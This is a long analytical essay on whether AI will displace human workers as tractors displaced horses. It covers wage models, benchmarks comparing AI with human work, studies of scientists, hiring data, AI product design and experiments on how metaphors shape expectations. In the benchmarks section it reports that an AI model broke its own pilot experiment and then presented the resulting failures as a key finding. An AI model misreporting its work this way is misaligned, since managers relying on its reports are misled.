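Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or answer 1,000 letters in a day, while a person can draft one contract or answer 20 letters. The person is worse at both. But if the person answers 20 letters instead of drafting a contract, the system has time to draft two more contracts. The person's work is therefore still useful, and there is a gain of one contract to share.

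However, the person's pay for the day can't exceed the price of those two contracts. If a draft sells for $50, the limit is $100. If competition between AI systems pushes the price down to $5, the limit is $10, which won't cover the rent even though the person still has a comparative advantage in answering letters.

Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published in January 2025, that comparative advantage shows both sides benefit from trading but sets no minimum on what either side earns. When people are the only workers, wages that stay below subsistence eventually recover, because hunger reduces the number of workers. Barnett argues that with AGI, the cost of running the machines would set the lower limit on wages instead.

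Horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives the example of a tractor that can plow five acres a day or haul 50 ton-miles, and a horse that can plow one acre or haul five ton-miles. (A ton-mile is one ton moved one mile.) If the horse plows one acre, the tractor can haul ten more ton-miles. A farmer with both should use the horse for plowing as long as hauling those ten ton-miles earns more than the horse's feed costs for the day. If it earns less, the farmer should sell the horse, even though it still has a comparative advantage in plowing.

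The essay acknowledges that feed got cheaper as tractors spread, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. Hay lost half its price between 1910 and 1930. By itself, cheaper feed should have helped horses keep their jobs. The essay suggests that horses probably became too expensive because of costs that didn't fall, such as stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time. This weakens the parallel with human workers a little, because tractors made oats and hay cheaper, but AI might make nearly everything a person buys cheaper, so a lower wage could go further.

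### Why two models give different answers

Barnett and Restrepo both assume AGI that can do all human work, and they reach different conclusions about pay.

Barnett starts from a standard equation for total output, in which *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, *A* is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is aALᵃ⁻¹KᵇWᶜ. AGI that can stand in for people counts as more *L*. The exponents used here are 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, chosen only for illustration. If AGI multiplies the labor supply by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84 percent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage falls by 37 percent, because land hasn't grown. A 59 percent improvement in technology would then restore the original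 wage.

Barnett thinks technology may well improve enough that wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. But technology can't improve forever, and land and energy will eventually run short. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He calls these figures guesses, and he didn't derive them from the equation.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks how much computing power it would take to replace each kind of work. Employers won't pay people more for the work than that computing power costs. As computing power grows without limit, the economy grows with it but wages don't keep up, so labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage doesn't leave some essential task entirely to people. The economy can't keep growing if an essential task is limited to what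 people can supply, so AI ends up doing part of every such task, and the cost of its computing power determines the price of that work.

Even so, total wages in this model never fall below their level before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and kept producing exactly as before, they would earn at least their old wages. A competitive economy already puts everyone where they produce most, so workers outside the zone must be worth at least as much. This holds for workers as a group, but people with a scarce skill can still take a large pay cut when AI learns it.

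As Restrepo says, the argument fails if production needs something else that is scarce, such as land, because people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. The two models differ on this point. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and argues that wages and rents together would still rise because people own the land. Horses owned no land, and a team could have gone on plowing as before only on land that farmers with tractors also wanted.

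In Restrepo's model, the suddenness Jones describes depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when they can spare the capacity, and wages move gradually. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each discovery spreads at once. Wages then drop abruptly when AI can do the last task workers could fall back on.

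Restrepo's result concerns the distant future and gives no dates. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, an estimate from 2023, and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers, which would have to double between 16 and 23 times to match them. For similar reasons, the hosts of a podcast published by Empiricrafting doubted that the model is very informative about the next hundred years. One of them gave a 71 percent chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, up from 70 percent before reading the paper.

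### Retraining

People can change occupations, and over the past two centuries they have done so on an enormous scale. A horse that lost its place on a coach route could pull a cart, but it couldn't learn a different kind of work. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* relies on workers' ability to change occupations even in its most extreme scenario, where the American economy is 32 percent larger by 2030 because of AI. Workers leave office and other cognitive occupations, where pay ends up 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations grows faster than it would have without AI.

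Leontief replied that displaced workers have no more guarantee of another job than displaced horses had. Barnett replies that AGI, as he defines it, could also do any job a worker retrains for. Retraining is a good defense as long as AI leaves some occupations unaffected, which Anthropic's scenario assumes it will.

*What about the horses*, a reply to Barnett, argues that people are better placed than horses because new technology and capital make people more productive, while horses can't use either. But a canal towpath and a barge made a horse 50 times as productive, so horses could benefit from technology too. People's employment depends on whether the tools that help them improve fast enough to keep up with machines that work alone. *Learning more from horse employment history* tests this in a simple model. In the model, people could stay employed indefinitely if the helpful tools kept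 pace, but human labor eventually became obsolete if those tools improved by 1 or 2 percent a year and full automation improved by 10 percent or more.

### Customers who want a person

Unlike horses, workers are also customers. *What about the horses* predicts that people will own the AI systems and spend the gains on things that other people can make. On this view, there will always be work because human wants are endless.

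Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who are otherwise fairly hopeful, reject the idea that demand alone will keep people employed. Demand for transport grew enormously in the 20th century, but that didn't keep horses in work. Customers create jobs for people only if they buy something that people supply better or more cheaply than machines, or if they specifically want a person to supply it. Korinek goes further and says the economy could run without human customers, "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines."

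Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider people's desire for other humans the strongest reason why human labor won't disappear soon. People go to plays and ball games to see what other people can do, and regulars choose a bar partly for the company. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss this "relational sector" as something that may stay scarce. The remaining jobs for horses, such as racing, likewise depend on people specifically wanting horses.

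Bostrom notes that nobody has built a perfect imitation of a horse, so we don't know how many riders would insist on a real one. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human if the alternative were much better, and asks whether parents would deny a sick child a superb AI doctor in order to have a human one. In his model, people may permanently keep jobs where the human touch matters, but at wages that don't grow. People do value human company, but nobody knows whether that preference could provide work for a few percent of the workforce or most of it.

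### Owning things and voting

Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but living standards to soar, because people will also have income from investments and other sources. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, so they have an interest in this optimistic forecast.

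The objection is that most people own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that the poorer half of a population generally holds little more than 5 percent of its wealth. In 2014 the richest 1 percent held 48 percent of the world's wealth. A family that lives on wages and rents its home would gain almost nothing from a boom in the value of data centers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest a "robot dividend" modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land. A government would have to set up any of these, so for most people the protection that ownership offers depends on their vote.

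Alaskans voted for their fund by two to one, but it is easier to vote for such a scheme when the money comes from oil than from a new tax on the country's most powerful companies. Korinek points out that the present tax system depends on people having wages to tax. Leontief favored shorter hours combined with payments from outside the market, and warned that building the institutions for this would be neither easy nor smooth.

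Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people, unlike horses, can revolt. People can also strike, but a strike works only because employers need the strikers' work. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, and that after AGI "we would not be missed." Workers who want a share in the machines would therefore do better to bargain for it while employers still need them.

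## What AI systems have replaced so far, measured against human work

The argument about horses concerns an AI that can do all the work employers pay people for, which nobody has built as of December 2026. AI systems have taken over many tasks, including some that the best mathematicians had failed to do, but it is hard to name a whole occupation they have replaced. Estimates of their progress vary widely, partly because researchers have several ways of measuring AI against people.

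### The human yardstick

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a party game. A hidden man and woman talk with a judge, and each tries to convince the judge that they are the woman. Turing asked whether a machine could take the man's place. Most people know a simpler version, the Turing test, in which the judge has to tell a machine from a person. In both versions the machine does well if it can pass for a person, so it is measured against human behavior, as in the last of the five assumptions.

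"Human-level AI" also describes a system by the people it could replace, and its meaning depends on which people and which tasks the speaker has in mind. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) counts a system as AGI if it matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer. Mollick thinks Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, almost meets this definition. But the definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. An AI could meet it and still be unable to do all paid work.

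In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford argued that measuring machines against people was holding back their field. They pointed out that the Turing test rewards a machine for hiding whatever it does better than people. The program that won the Loebner competition, a contest based on the test, was designed to make occasional typing errors and correct them at human speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs. The test also gives no credit for partial success, so it can't measure progress.

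### Aircraft that would fail as birds

Hayes and Ford compared the Turing test to judging an aircraft by whether an observer could tell it from a bird. Inventors had roughly followed that standard for centuries. Some put beaks on their flying machines, and a textbook on airplane design still included flapping wings in 1911. Hayes and Ford thought this had been sensible at first, because while nobody knew how birds flew, copying everything was a good way to find out which parts mattered. The Wright brothers got further by treating power, lift, stability and steering as separate problems. They used whatever solved each one, including box kites and launch catapults, which have no counterpart in a bird.

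Hayes and Ford wanted AI researchers to stop imitating humans, as aircraft designers had stopped imitating birds, and to build machines that amplify human thinking the way hydraulic power amplifies muscle. Airplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but none can land on a branch or scoop a fish out of the sea. They would all fail a Turing test that compared their flight with a bird's, but passengers don't need them to pass it.

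The comparison with flight is also an analogy, and it has limits. Feathers and flapping were a distraction for aircraft designers because a fixed wing can produce lift without them. In AI, imitation has been very productive. Language models first learn to predict human-written text, and systems built this way can also write software and prove theorems. Most people now use AI through conversation, although Hayes and Ford expected a truly human-like program to be "nearly useless" and suspected that human conversation might always be beyond computers.

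They were much closer to right about what such machines could do. They wrote that a collection of AI techniques would be "superhumanly accomplished in some ways, curiously inept in others."

There is also a good case for measuring AI against humans. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad reads Turing as asking whether machines can do what thinkers like us can do, which anyone can observe from their performance. Employers ask much the same question. A publisher deciding whether to use AI for proofreading wants to know if the proofs are good enough to print without another check, a standard set by human proofreaders. The publisher doesn't care whether the AI reads like a person. Similarly, an army giving up its carrier pigeons needed to know whether radio would get messages through as reliably, although airlines never needed to compare their planes with birds.

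Comparing AI with human performance is a reasonable way to judge whether it will replace somebody, but much less useful for predicting what else people will do with it. Similarly, counting horses in 1910 would not have helped anyone predict how far Americans would later drive.

### A good score and a failed task

The research group Epoch AI applied the employer's standard to its own work. It gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a checklist of what they would expect from an employee, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the checklist on average.

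Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it, so the result shouldn't be read as two-thirds of an employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A manager would have had to spend time checking the details of the experiment to spot the mistake, and would have been worse off than with no report if they missed it.

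In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

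The result slightly understates AI's ability to replace people, because Epoch had already dropped chart-making from the test. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task. A test that drops each task once AI masters it will always show AI failing. The sample is also small and comes from a single research organization whose staff write the checklists.

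The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work, with 240 freelance projects that include architectural drawings, animations and web apps and cost an average of $600 each. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and count a project as a success only if a client would find the AI's work at least as good. When the index began, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 percent about eight months later, in July 2026.

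AI can also fail at things that almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models gave the right answer 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

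Kelly's team started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam doesn't measure how often AI fails at easy questions in general. But it shows why a high score on single answers may not be enough to justify giving AI a whole job. If a job has ten steps and AI gets each one right 97 percent of the time, it will get all ten right only 74 percent of the time, assuming independent errors.

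| Test | What it counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam, single try | Right answers to easy questions | 98% |
| Humanity's First Exam, consistency | Right answers across repeated tries and variants | 92% |
| Epoch AI's work tasks, November 2026 | Checklist items met | about 82% |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | Projects as good as a professional's | 16% |
| Epoch AI's work tasks, November 2026 | Tasks done to the employee standard | none |

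People can quote the top of this table to argue that AI has nearly caught up with humans, or the bottom to argue that it is far behind. The last two rows are more relevant to forecasts about replacement, since a client can't use two-thirds of an architectural drawing. The results in those rows could also change quickly even if models improve steadily on the checklist, as results did in chess.

### Ten thousand mathematicians who can't count mugs

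Some of AI's results are beyond what any one person could do. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year 440 years.

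People disagree about how much credit the agents deserve. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Either way, no employer could have hired 10,000 mathematicians for four days and kept them all on one problem.

Kelly and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes result in their introduction because it contrasts sharply with the coffee mugs. In people, certain abilities tend to occur together. Anyone who can do research on fluid equations can also count mugs, so an employer can test a few skills at an interview and safely assume many others. But an AI model's performance at mathematics doesn't show how well it can read a simple picture, or vice versa. Calling a system "human-level" because it does one task well encourages people to assume it has the other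 abilities a person would have.

### Faster scientists and longer queues

Scientists use AI more than most other workers, so they are a good group to study for early effects. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

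A scientist who finished a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours, and used the other seven just as productively, would get about a fifth more done. But whether that leads to a fifth more discoveries depends on which work got faster. About 41 percent of the researchers said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. They also reported spending a lot of time checking what AI produced.

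Suppose the researchers in a laboratory think of ten hypotheses a month and can test five. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses but doesn't speed up experiments, they still test five, and their backlog grows by 15 a month instead of five. They may still make more discoveries if AI helps them pick the five best ideas. However, the researchers in the survey also reported a tilt toward safer questions, which might reduce this benefit.

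*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that tasks "that AI may not yet be very good at" still limit discovery. The economists' task models would predict this.

In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI economists Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of a typical scientist's use. On average, the scientists asked for a clarification, check or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. AI didn't necessarily complete the other two-thirds unaided, because a scientist who asked for nothing further may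 have fixed the answer by hand or given up on it.

Neither study can show how much AI has changed science. The seven hours are the researchers' own estimate, and people aren't always good at judging how long a task would have taken without help. Usage logs record what scientists asked for, but not what they would have done without AI. The scientists who use AI most may also have the most work that suits it. Both studies come largely from companies that sell the AI being studied, though Codreanu's team included university researchers and reported the backlog as well as the savings.

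Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment, giving AI to a randomly chosen half of a group of laboratories and counting the confirmed findings from each half a few years later. Any difference would probably be due to AI, but by then the AI in the experiment would be long out of date.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made a famous failed forecast about AI and jobs. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later radiologists are in greater demand, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) points out that Hinton was not wrong about the technology. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging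 products, which spot possible tumors, measure organs and help draft reports.

Hinton mistook reading scans for the whole job. Radiologists also compare what they see with the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain it to other doctors and sign the report. In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, which the Chicago article draws on, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks like this, which someone has to do together. A hospital that can't easily separate reading scans from the other tasks keeps its radiologists and gives them better tools.

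This is a convincing explanation of why Hinton was wrong, but it doesn't show that AI is good for radiologists' jobs. An aging population needs more scans, so demand would probably have risen without AI. Perhaps hospitals would be even shorter of radiologists if AI didn't do part of the work. Writers also choose radiology as an example because the forecast failed so publicly, and one occupation can't represent the rest. Translators' and illustrators' jobs may be easier to separate into tasks. And ten years is not very long, since the number of bank tellers held up for decades before it fell.

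Newer forecasts are bolder. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The *Chicago Booth Review* article compares such warnings with Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines could do any human work within 20 years. Simon's error is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weak evidence about the abilities of AI in 2026, which can do a great deal that Simon's machines could not.

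### Jobs that nobody advertised

If AI is reducing employment, the first sign may be in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study that found the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had followed its pre-pandemic trend. The study comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit set up to help workers adjust to AI. Two dozen companies and philanthropies back RAISE US, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

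White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. If white-collar employment had followed its earlier trend, it would have grown by about 800,000 over the same period, so it is now about 1.5 million jobs below that trend. The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

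As motor vehicles replaced horses, breeding fell much faster than the number of horses. A drop in hiring may likewise be an earlier sign that AI is replacing workers than a rise in unemployment. A company that expects AI to do more of its work can stop replacing people who leave, which is cheaper and less unpleasant than firing them.

In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, described in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said AI now does work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. The answers suggest that AI has replaced people in some tasks, but the survey doesn't show whether those people lost hours, did something else or were glad to give up the work.

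AI doesn't always save time. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Of the tasks where AI helped with part of the work, 37 percent took less time, compared with 53 percent of those where it did most or all of the work. Handing over more of the task may have saved the extra time, or workers may have handed over more when the task suited AI. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

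The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs has a bigger problem of the same kind. It measures the gap between actual employment and the pre-pandemic trend, so anything that pushed employment off that trend contributes to it. Many companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and may have had too many office workers afterward. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made expansion more expensive. The timing also counts against AI as the only cause. In April 2023, GPT-4 had been out for only a month, and few employers could have handed much work over to it. AI is a more plausible cause of weak hiring in 2026 than of the start of the decline.

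A comparison of occupations would provide stronger evidence that AI reduced hiring if it showed that hiring fell most where people use AI most, and began to fall only after they started using it. Even then, the two explanations would be hard to separate, because software companies were among the most eager users of AI and had also hired especially freely during the pandemic. For now, the study is good evidence that white-collar hiring is weak, but only suggestive evidence about why.

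### The e-mail assistant

Product designers also have to consider whether software made for people is the right place for AI. In *AI Horseless Carriages*, Koomen (2025), a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued that many AI products are bad because they copy older software. The essay's main example is the assistant in Google's Gmail, which drafts an e-mail from a user's typed request. When Koomen tried it on a message to a colleague, the draft was wordy, oddly formal and nothing like Koomen's own writing.

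*AI Horseless Carriages* (Downes, 2025) quotes a passage in which Koomen blames the Gmail team for adding AI to their existing e-mail program without asking what they would build from scratch. Koomen's alternative reads e-mail instead of writing it. A demonstration in the essay sorts an inbox by category and urgency, archives some messages and drafts replies to others. It runs on GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model even in 2025, which suggests that the Gmail assistant's design was more at fault than the limits of AI at the time.

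The demonstration depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In most products the company writes these and users can't see them. Koomen thinks users should be able to edit them. A user might tell the assistant to archive all sales pitches, put messages from family first and keep replies under three sentences. According to the summary in Slashdot's *YC Partner Argues Most AI Apps Are Currently 'Horseless Carriages'*, developers should give people tools to build their own agents instead of finished agents.

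Koomen's essay, quoted by lennxa in *AI Horseless Carriages*, overstates the history when it says that the first tools made with a new technology "inevitably fail" because they copy the old way of doing things. Frank Duryea won the Chicago race in a car descended from a secondhand carriage, and electric motors did useful work in factories that kept their old shafts. Copying limited what these machines could do, but it did not make them fail. The Gmail draft has a more specific defect. Writing a short e-mail was already quick, so an assistant that needs instructions and then corrections can easily take more time than it saves.

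The entrepreneur Elias Torres agreed with Koomen about the problem but not the solution. In *Why I'm Not Building Horseless Carriages*, Torres (2025) objected that Koomen assumes people want detailed control over AI and that personal style matters in every exchange. This is a serious objection, since someone who wants to spend less time on e-mail may not want to spend an evening writing rules for it. Koomen could reply that a few people would write good instructions and others could copy them. An assistant could also learn a user's style from old messages, without any instructions. Who is right depends on how many people would edit the prompt if they could, and whether doing so would get them better results.

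Koomen had criticized the Gmail team for keeping the old e-mail program, but others thought Koomen hadn't gone far enough, because the redesign still relied on e-mail. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a4isms called the redesigned assistant a faster horse, since people would still be reading and writing e-mail, only more quickly. Another commenter, mgdev, noted that the essay still imagines a person at each end of an e-mail. If the sender's AI turns three facts into four polite paragraphs and the recipient's AI turns them back into three facts, the two programs might as well exchange the facts directly.

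Since then, some AI products have moved beyond drafting text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that can operate other software to fill in online forms, update customer records, organize a calendar and put summaries into an e-mail draft. The model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

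This does part of what Koomen's essay asked for, since the AI takes over dull work instead of helping a person type. But it works through screens, buttons and forms designed for people, so in another sense it is more of a horseless carriage than the Gmail assistant was. Companies can adopt it without replacing anything they already have, much as the owners of the textile mill put motors in the basement and left the shafts upstairs. A customer database used only by AI agents would not need forms, but a company will probably keep them as long as some of its staff still fill them in.

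## Experiments and surveys on how comparisons shape expectations of AI

A comparison may change what people expect of AI, or it may only express what they already expected. Critics of horseless-carriage thinking usually assume the former. An illustrator who calls AI a thief might distrust it because she has heard other people use the word, or she might have chosen the word because a company trained an image generator on her drawings. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by asking people for their favorite comparisons, but they can with an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different comparisons and checks whether the groups answer differently.

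### A beast or a virus

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighborhood, and the rest that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighborhood. Both groups saw the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do about the crime.

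The researchers had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus loose in a city. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then cage or kill it, while everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find the source and stop it spreading. So if readers carried the metaphor over to crime, the beast group should have asked for more police and prisons, and the virus group for better schools and less poverty.

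In the beast group, 74 percent proposed enforcement, compared with 56 percent in the virus group. Only 15 students picked out the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them, while most underlined the statistics.

Four more online experiments examined how this worked. When the two versions differed by a single word ("Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus"), the figures were 71 and 54 percent. When people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report with no metaphor in it, the gap disappeared, so having the word in mind was not enough to cause it. In one experiment, people chose what to investigate before giving advice, and 40 percent of the beast group chose the police or prisons, against 22 percent of the virus group. When the metaphor was moved from the first sentence to the last, this gap disappeared too.

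Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people read everything after it. A city whose "defense systems have weakened" sounds different if the threat is an animal than if it is an infection. They reported that the metaphors shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans' answers differed from everyone else's by only 8. In their 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, they gave people a list of solutions to choose from and again found an effect.

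### What survived replication

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, noticed that the original experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether describing crime as a beast had increased support for policing or describing it as a virus had reduced it. They added a report that began "Crime is a problem." In two of their four experiments, they also had people rank five policies both before and after reading.

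The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments, the largest of which had 1,026 participants. On a scale from 0 (both of a person's top choices were reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement), the averages in that experiment were 1.10 for "problem," 1.05 for "beast" and 1.09 for "virus." Reading the crime report did change people's minds, whichever word it used. In the second experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterward.

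Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the problem was one of the five policies, which combined neighborhood watch programs with community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement because 35 people in an earlier survey had given it an average of 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). When 242 people rated it in 2014, the average was 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted it as reform and pooled part of Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own. They found the effect again, but it was much smaller than before.

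| Experiment | People | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, students suggest solutions | 485 | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| 2011, one-word difference | 253 | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| 2014, top choice of five, original wording | 350 | 52% | 58% | −6 |
| 2015, pooled data, neighborhood watch counted as reform | 876 | 34% | 30% | 4 |
| 2015, choice between patrols and education | 521 | 61% | 53% | 8 |

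The recoding is defensible, since the new ratings date from about the same time as the answers. But under the old coding, the pooled data show the reverse effect, with the virus group more in favor of enforcement. The finding isn't very secure, because its direction depends on how one ambiguous policy is classified.

The last row of the table avoids this problem by leaving out neighborhood watch. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a p-value of 0.039 for that row, but it comes from a test of whether more than half of all the answers matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly, assuming they were about the same size, gives a p-value of about 0.08. A gap at least this large would turn up about 8 times in 100 if the metaphor made no difference.

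Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, describe their experiment with 115 people as a success, but the result is shaky. They found the effect using a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction, and after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

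So a one-word metaphor may shift opinion by a few points, but probably not by 18. The earlier comparison with political parties has also reversed, with party now making a larger difference than the metaphor. In the two-choice experiment, 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats preferred patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the one between the metaphors.

Even if a comparison does change readers' views, that doesn't prove it fooled them. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), including Thibodeau, argue in their review *The Psychology of Framing* that people respond sensibly to messages that give them different information. Someone who reads that crime is a virus may reasonably infer that the writer has seen it spread from place to place. Comparisons about AI could inform readers in the same way. When Andy Jones compared the fate of horses with that of his own job at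 Anthropic, even readers who already knew what had happened to horses learned that an insider took the idea seriously.

### The travel agent who was introduced as a toddler

Crime is familiar, and most people have opinions about it. A comparison might have more influence when people meet something new. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues tested this with a conversational AI system in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020).

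Participants believed they were dealing with an AI system, but a hidden person typed the replies. This method, known as "Wizard of Oz," was meant to give every participant an equally capable system. Each participant first saw a metaphor for the system and then used the system to plan a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris, comparing packages before choosing one. The hidden operators didn't know which metaphor the participant had seen.

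The researchers picked the metaphors based on how other people had rated each one's warmth and competence, which many psychologists regard as the two main qualities by which people judge each other. A toddler, for example, is warm but not very competent, while a shrewd executive is the opposite.

Two older theories make opposite predictions about how a flattering description affects people's ratings. Assimilation theory holds that people see what they expect to see, so the description should raise ratings. Contrast theory holds that people notice the gap between what they expected and what they got, so it should lower them.

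Each theory was right about one of the dimensions. Khadpe and colleagues' 260 participants found the system more usable, and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it, when the metaphor suggested low competence. But those who expected a warm system liked it better and talked to it for longer. Competence and warmth may work differently because a traveler can check whether the system found a suitable package, while whether a typed sentence is friendly depends a good deal on how one reads it.

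A second study confirmed that people's willingness to adopt the system fell quickly as the metaphor implied more competence. In a third study, however, people said they would rather try systems that sounded competent and warm.

Designers therefore face a trade-off in how they describe a product. People who haven't used it can judge it only by its description, so a modest description gives them little reason to try it. Once they have used it, they can compare it with the description, and modesty then helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 people try a service presented as an expert and 20 of them keep using it, while 20 of 100 try one presented as a beginner and 15 keep using it. The service presented as a beginner retains a much larger share of the people who try it, but the one presented as an expert still ends up with more users.

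A product sold as a replacement for a human professional is in the expert's position. The name "AI travel agent" makes the product's purpose clear and gets people to try it, but it also encourages them to judge it against a good travel agent. This is the fifth assumption of a replacement analogy, that the old thing is the standard for judging the new one, and here it may lose the seller customers.

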